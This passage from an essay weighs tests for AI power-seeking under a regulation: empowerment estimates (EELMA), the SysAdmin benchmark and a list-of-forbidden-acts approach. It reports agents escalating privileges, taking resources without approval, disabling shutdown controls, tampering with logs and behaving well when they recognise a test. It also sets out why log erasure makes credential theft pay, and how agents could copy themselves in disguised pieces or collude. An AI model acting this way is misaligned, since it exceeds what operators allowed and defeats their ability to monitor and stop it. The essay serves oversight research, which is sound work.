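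*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) instead uses potential empowerment, which depends on the most informative behaviour available to the agent. By that measure, the agent with credentials would score 2.32 bits even if it always chose the third machine. Potential empowerment is closer to POWER because it concerns what the agent could do. However, a tester has to search over possible behaviours to estimate it, whereas EELMA needs only recordings.

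When the states are web pages, nobody can count how often each one follows each action. EELMA instead trains a neural network on a matching exercise. The program takes an observation and an action from a recording, together with an observation from later in the same recording. It converts each text into a short list of numbers and mixes the later observation with others from different recordings. The network learns to pick out the right one, first from the current observation alone and then with the action as well. The estimate is the average difference between the network's two scores for the true later observation:

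Ê = average of [score(o, a, o*) − score(o, o*)]

Here o is the current observation and o* the later one. If the action makes the later observation easier to identify, the action had some influence on it. Training takes about four hours on one specialised processor.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games small enough for direct counting, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 81 possible arrangements. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, so both methods put the states in nearly the same order. The sizes of the scores matched less closely. In the puzzle, EELMA averaged 0.223 bits, about a quarter below the directly calculated 0.295. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the puzzle, EELMA's average fell to 0.025 bits, although the puzzle had not changed. Errors like these may leave a ranking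 intact, but they would change whether an agent exceeded a legal limit expressed in bits.

### Why a cap on empowerment would penalise competence

Song and colleagues also tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment also earned more reward for completing tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

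The researchers expected this relationship because of a mathematical result that they adapted from earlier work by Vivek Myers and colleagues. For γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here J is the agent's total reward averaged over randomly drawn goals, with a bonus for varied choices. β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. For a given β, an agent can have high empowerment only if J is also high. Like the theorems, EELMA averages over many goals, but it uses the real agent instead of an ideal one, much as suboptimal POWER does. The result assumes that the agent can eventually reach every state from any starting state, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent can be permanently shut down.

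A cap on empowerment would therefore penalise competence. On an airline customer-service benchmark, three versions of the same model, from smallest to largest, scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits. All three had the same tools, but a limit of 0.72 bits would ban the largest because it used them better. A developer could also comply by making an agent worse. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered one agent's score in the grid game from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

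Incompetence can also raise an agent's score. In a retail version of the customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid tool calls and got many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B scored surprisingly high on WebArena's copy of Reddit because it left the simulated site in 43 of 106 recordings, most often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this score as inflated because the detours did not help with the tasks. A regulator might be more interested in the detours, because the agent went where its testers did not intend.

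Two laboratories could also disagree about the same recordings. Song and colleagues trained the estimator three times on the WebArena data, with different random seeds. GPT-4o's scores on the Reddit copy were 0.760, 0.715 and 0.656 bits, so it would have exceeded a limit of 0.7 bits in two of the three runs.

EELMA looks more useful for finding moments a person should review. In one experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o managed to log in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error.) EELMA can therefore detect the kind of gain that ordinary POWER does not capture in the stolen-PIN example.

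But the task required this login, so the high score reflected new access, not a violation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they propose EELMA as a preliminary screen. They also say that EELMA does not capture indirect influence over others' beliefs and decisions, which the Beijing rule covers.

### SysAdmin and its definition of power-seeking

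*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks require. This definition is closer to the everyday meaning of "unduly" because it compares an agent's acts with its task. An agent that needs administrator rights for its job may therefore use them, but it may not add a secret key that lets it return later.

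They credit the definition to Alexander Pan and colleagues, who in 2023 published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games. The benchmark's own power score works differently. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and adds up labels for four sources of it: physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being, and social influence. The score doesn't account for whether the player needed the power. It is easier to apply in a game, where annotators can label every scene in advance, than in a working company.

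Like EELMA, the MACHIAVELLI power score is hard to separate from competence. In ten of the games, an agent trained to win earned about two and a half times as many points as a random agent, and its power score was 64 percent higher. When Mujtaba and colleagues let a set of ethical classifiers choose every action, the power score fell to 12 percent below the random agent's, but the points also fell to the random agent's level.

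Neither definition is derived from POWER, because neither averages over goals. SysAdmin uses the theorems only as a reason to expect that capable agents will seek power, and then tests for power-seeking directly.

### What SysAdmin found

The judges in Azarm and colleagues' experiment looked for five categories of behaviour:

- self-preservation, such as creating a way to keep running
- increased autonomy, such as unnecessary privilege escalation
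- resource acquisition, such as hoarding computing capacity
- environment modification, such as unauthorised changes to the system
- strategic concealment, such as tampering with logs

Seven models each attempted the same ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. Each condition included one, both or neither of two messages: a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, and a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and the stated reasoning and flagged 51 runs for power-seeking. It flagged 2 percent of runs with neither message and 1 percent with only the threat, so the threat did not increase power-seeking overall.

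Human reviewers overturned 11 of the 51 flags. After correction, the rates were 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 percent for GPT-5.2, 1.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4 Fast. The other three models were below 1 percent. As a positive control, the researchers explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The test can therefore detect blatant cases, but this result gives less assurance about subtle ones.

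The researchers also assumed that the judge had missed nothing. They reviewed 51 of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, then an unstated number more, and found no power-seeking. By themselves, 51 clean results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7 percent, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times the 40 that the reviewers confirmed.

Deciding what a task required was difficult. Azarm and colleagues say that their judges faced the same ambiguity as the models and tended to flag too much, so the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions. Under the new instructions, the judges did not count unneeded administrator commands that were standard practice. Another team might reasonably have counted these commands and reported higher rates.

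Some of the confirmed cases are also debatable. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes returned to failed tasks to raise its pass rate above 70 percent, openly explained that it was doing so, and was scored for self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished one task and started the next in the visible queue without being told to. The judge counted this as environment modification, while the researchers thought some behaviour of this kind was hallucination.

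One way to check a judge model's scores is to have a second judge score the same responses and count how often the two agree. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this with InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of six behaviours, including evading shutdown and running copies of oneself. SysAdmin used a single judge, which was also one of the models being tested.

### A comparison with POWER

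The table compares the two tests with a POWER calculation against the five requirements for a compliance test.

| Requirement | POWER calculation | EELMA | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Yes, after someone fixes the goals, the discount rate and the states | Yes, in bits, for one agent in one setting | Partly: a percentage of tasks, but people must interpret "beyond what is necessary" |
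| Obtainable inputs | Only in small or closed settings | Yes, recordings of many runs | Yes, a sandbox and transcripts |
| Consistent results | Yes, if testers use the same model file and program | Only roughly: training seeds and wording change the score | Not shown: the result depends on the judge and its instructions |
| Justified threshold | No | No, and a cap penalises competence | Partly: zero unneeded acts is a natural limit, if people agree on what is needed |
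| Resistance to gaming | Weak if the developer describes the states | Weak: a less capable or more predictable agent scores lower | Weak: an agent can behave well when it recognises a test |

EELMA solves the problem with POWER's inputs, but its scores are less consistent. SysAdmin comes closest to measuring the conduct the Beijing rule forbids, mainly because it compares an agent's acts with its assigned task. But the agent's developer and a prosecutor could disagree about what nearly any task requires.

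### A list of forbidden acts

A regulator could avoid much of that disagreement by naming the forbidden acts in advance, such as privilege escalation without permission or tampering with an off-switch. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) shows how such a test could work. Each of its seven tasks offers an approved procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent short of computing credits can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program then checks the computer's final state to see whether the agent used the shortcut, so no judge has to decide what the task required.

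Ten models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 percent. A review of the transcripts supported 83 of the 86 findings, a much better record than that of SysAdmin's judge. (The researchers had added two of the 86 by hand.)

However, the 5.1 percent figure includes cases that were not clear violations. The differences between conditions reported by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues imply that 18 of the 86 cases occurred where the written policy permitted the shortcut and 14 where the policy was vague. The other 54 were clear violations, and in 37 of these the researchers had blocked the approved way to finish the task. A regulator using such a test would have to record whether the agent took the shortcut and, separately, whether the policy permitted it.

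The experiment also suggests that agents took the shortcut mostly to finish the job rather than to gain extra access for its own sake. When the policy permitted the shortcut, agents used it in 17 of 210 trials where it helped with the task, and once where it did not. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report the obstacle reduced violations from 13 of 18 trials to 4.

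Claude Opus 4.6 never used a shortcut in its 168 trials in *Instrumental Choices*, although SysAdmin gave it a corrected rate of 1 percent. The results are compatible, partly because SysAdmin counted returning to failed tasks as self-preservation, while the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* were specific acts such as disabling shutdown controls. Listing the prohibited acts by name makes this difference explicit before the test begins. If the 168 trials were independent, finding no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8 percent.

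### How the theorems could help choose the acts

The theorems could help decide which acts belong on the list. For each candidate act, an analyst would build a small model of a typical workplace and check whether the act helps with more goals than it hinders. Taking the credentials passes this check, and so does avoiding shutdown if the model represents shutdown as a single final state. The analyst needs only the direction of the effect, so the choice among symmetric reward distributions matters much less than it would for computing a score.

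A POWER calculation can also identify acts that raise POWER only in combination. Suppose a company catches half of all agents that take the credentials and shuts them down. Taking the credentials then has an expected POWER of 0.667, the same as keeping the ordinary account. If the agent can also erase the log that would expose it, its POWER rises to 0.833. Erasing the log doesn't give the agent access to any new machines, but in this model taking the credentials raises its POWER only if it can erase the log, which is a good reason to put log tampering on the list.

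If usefulness for many goals were the only criterion, the list would be far too long, because it would include acts like reading a manual. The regulator needs a second criterion, which the theorems do not supply, such as whether the act makes it harder for people to notice or correct what the agent does. Like Thorstad's premise-shifting objection, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the usefulness of self-preservation does not by itself establish a risk of catastrophe. A rule against tampering with an off-switch does not depend on that risk, because operators need to be able to stop an agent even when it has only an ordinary fault.

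Even this rule would have to specify who may give a shutdown order and how the agent can verify it, because an agent that obeys every purported shutdown order is easy to sabotage. In some SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert with a verification code and told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempts at social engineering, because they arrived as user messages and not as system messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and asked for signed credentials. The researchers recorded these refusals separately and left them out of the power-seeking rates.

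### What a list misses

An agent can achieve a forbidden result in ways that nobody listed. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no procedure can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that first runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs the dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will run the dangerous program, a tester would have to know whether the first one finishes, and no method can determine that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a prediction is possible in principle, but computing it can still take too long to be practical.

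This result is a serious obstacle to certifying an agent in advance, but less of one to enforcing a list of prohibited acts. An operating system can block any program from adding an administrator, and an inspector can check afterwards whether one was added. Enforcement is harder for acts with no single checkpoint, such as an agent copying its own files to another computer in small, disguised pieces.

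Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might have permission to request new accounts and another to approve them. Neither breaks a rule against granting itself access, but together they can create any number of accounts. A list would have to cover what a group of agents achieves as well as what each one does.

Lawful accumulation of resources and influence is even harder to cover with a list of forbidden acts. An agent could rent servers with its owner's approval, win customers and become the only party that understands a company's accounts, all without committing a forbidden act. A list of acts would miss persuasion as easily as a POWER limit would, and a ban on persuasion would also prohibit much ordinary work. Limits on spending and access could slow the accumulation of servers and money but would do little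 to limit an agent's influence over people.

Lee (2026) argues in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* that lists of specific violations never end and that regulators add to them only after something has gone wrong. Lee proposes testing a model's priorities instead, by making it choose repeatedly between pairs of values. A model crosses one of the proposed red lines if it ranks "power" among the top five of ten values. All seven models in the study ranked it ninth or tenth. Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet established whether these rankings predict what a model does when it acts freely.
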